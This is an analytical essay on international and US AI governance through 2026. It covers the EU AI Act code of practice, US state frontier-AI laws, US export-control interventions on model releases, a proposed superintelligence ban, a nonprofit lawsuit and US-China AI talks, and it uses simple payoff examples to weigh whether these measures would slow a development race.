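Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, with a mandate that emphasised crime and national security and left out bias. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems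 and resist foreign rules that he considered burdensome.

CAISI continued testing models under its new name. Brookings reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. American officials can therefore examine models from more companies than they could under the administration that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, although the current administration avoids the declaration's language.

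### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, test for dangers including loss of control, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

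The signatories also promise to develop or release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This comes closest of these measures to limiting development, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, which neither the British nor the American institute can do.

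The AI Act contains the clearest trace of the Bletchley Declaration in any law. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal rules, legislators wrote that "international approaches" had drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase copied from the declaration. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, five weeks after the summit, but they had been discussing rules for powerful models since before the summit. The declaration therefore probably gave them a description of the danger rather than the idea of regulating it.

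The International AI Safety Report is more loosely connected to the code. Bengio led the report while also chairing the working group that drafted the code's measures for reducing severe risks, so it is hard to say what the report itself added.

American states have acted where Congress has not. The dates and duties in this table come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

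| State law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

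None of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. None seems to cite the 2023 statement or the Bletchley Declaration, but the California law is indirectly linked to the International AI Safety Report.

California's SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which was co-sponsored in 2024 by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organiser of the 2023 statement. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the experts used the International AI Safety Report's classification of risks and recommended more transparency. Legislators then cited the experts' work in the findings of SB 53. The link between the international report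 and SB 53 is real but weak, since the experts drew on many sources and would probably have recommended transparency anyway.

New York legislators first passed a bill with a similar prohibition, which barred companies from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on condition that they bring it closer to California's law. As in California, a duty to publish replaced the limit on releases.

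Publishing a framework can still help developers coordinate. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined if it doesn't follow the framework it publishes or if it makes materially false statements about the risks, so rivals have more reason to believe the framework. But fines, like public criticism, may also lead companies to promise less, and the law lets each company decide how strict its framework should be.

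### The American controls of 2026

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden issued his main order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Eighteen months later, his administration was intervening in individual AI releases more forcefully than Biden's ever had.

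The US government rejected international rules on AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said on 1 June 2026 that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. He said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on harms such as cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided. His examples did not include loss of control over AI systems.

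The administration is willing to sign some joint documents. Brookings notes that later that month the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring economic growth from AI. But the administration has turned down texts that could lead to limits, as well as the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no limits.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Officials choose the models through a classified process. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence, and Brookings notes that it does not mention testing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, so it is unclear whether the people with the most experience evaluating models will get early access.

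Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that, in practice, companies now need permission.

The motive appears to be national security. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from adversaries, and under the June order the Treasury also coordinates the search for software flaws in critical infrastructure. AI models had become far better at finding such flaws that spring, which is a likelier cause than any shared document. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their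 products. If the administration had mainly feared losing control of AI, it would have had less reason to penalise companies for being cautious.

These interventions delayed releases, so they count as the middle degree of restraint. They would do little to end a race. Suppose that, at a danger of 0.25, a government makes one of the two developers in the earlier example hold while the other carries on. The developer that holds has an expected payoff of −3.5 instead of −2, its rival's is 2.5, and catastrophe is as likely as before. A rule that applied equally to both would be worth 6 to each.

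Secrecy is a further weakness of the testing framework. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the system works. A developer that does not know what test its rival's model had to pass cannot tell whether the government is holding everyone to the same standard, and China's government knows even less about the testing.

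### A proposed ban and a lawsuit

The strongest measure before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* had asked for something similar a year earlier, but this does not show that Sanders and Casar took the idea from them.

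The bill has not become law. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the new session. Trump could veto either measure. The narrower ban is closer to what worried AI company employees in July, so it might attract more support, but inspectors would need access to a company's research to enforce it.

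On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the target as more capable systems, and adds that the groups also want to bar AI systems from directing research into such systems on their own.

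The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are unlawful under other rules. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. To show that they were harmed themselves, the groups say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat from AI.

Much of the groups' evidence comes from the defendants' own warnings, which the groups say are correct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a document Anthropic filed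 the same week for its share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In these opening pages the groups quote each leader's individual remarks and do not use the 2023 statement. Someone who had sued OpenAI earlier quoted the statement in full in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, and stressed that Altman had signed it. Altman's signature was meant to show other people that he was worried, but the plaintiff used it to argue that he was acting knowingly.

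Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than others. Altman may have been joking in 2015, as that plaintiff conceded. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk, because investors can sue if it omits one. Amodei's 25 per cent is stronger evidence, because he did not have to give a number and his is higher than most researchers' estimates.

If courts accept such evidence, admitting danger will become legally riskier, which could make a signature more informative. In the earlier example, a signature raised the chance that a rival was worried from 20 per cent to only about 33 per cent. Suppose fear of lawsuits means that only one in ten unworried developers and half of the worried ones would sign. A signature would then raise the chance to about 56 per cent. But there would be fewer signatures, and lawyers at a worried company might well advise it to say nothing.

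In the example, the defendants would gain by losing the case. At a danger of 0.10, two developers that race expect 1.6 each, and neither will hold back by choice, but a court order that bound both would give each of them 6. The court cannot bind Chinese developers, however, and if they kept racing, the American companies could lose their lead without making anyone much safer.

The nonprofits' suit may never lead to a freeze, because a judge may decide that freezing an industry is a matter for legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by the day after it was filed.

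### The UN Global Dialogue

The United States took part at working level in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings reports that Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the dialogue. Most other groups put safety first, but governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first. That order is reasonable for a poor country with no frontier developer, since it can do little about how companies elsewhere train their models. Still, governments' priorities suggest that the dialogue is unlikely to produce limits, and the UN has so far authorised only one more session.

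A private discussion of the summer's summits that Brookings held on 23 July offers some evidence that shared reports influence what officials believe. Participants thought that views of AI's risks were converging across forums, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. They spoke anonymously and their number is not public, so this is only an impression, but it is the kind of effect the report was meant to have. The risks they listed included lost jobs, biosecurity and threats to personal autonomy. Some also thought the talks in Geneva had been too abstract.

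China has used such meetings to build institutions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host. Xi called there for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. He did not offer to limit what Chinese companies develop. China has required developers to register public chatbots and assess their security since August 2023, but those rules predate the Bletchley summit and mostly concern what the chatbots say.

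### The United States and China

Since endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China have accepted limits on how they would use AI in war, but none on how they develop it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real mutual limit, but each could easily keep it whatever the other did, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf.

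Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to attend, but Beijing can see it too, and a government that suspects its rival of using the talks to gather intelligence will be less frank about its own accidents. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, suggested that the talks mattered more for showing that both governments now treat AI as strategic infrastructure than for any agreement they might produce.

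The dialogue and incident channel followed in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is trivial, but it shows that one government's announcement does not prove what the other accepted.

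American officials quickly set limits on the talks. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

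Shared testing methods could still help the two governments agree on a threshold, because they first need to measure the same thing. The incident channel is less developed. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government that sends an alert also admits that it lost control of a model, so it may prefer to keep quiet unless the other side is likely to notice.

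Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions ten days after his speech. The Chinese account of the same meeting does not mention it. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi repeated his call for human control of AI and that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". China may well accept the limit, since it fits what Xi has said for years. But so far only the United States has publicly called it an agreement, so it is a weaker commitment than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons.

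That same week the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips again. AsiaOne reported that the new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. These controls are the most direct limit either government has placed on frontier AI development since the Bletchley summit, and the United States imposed them on its rival. They may slow China down, but they give Beijing no reason to expect Washington to slow down too.
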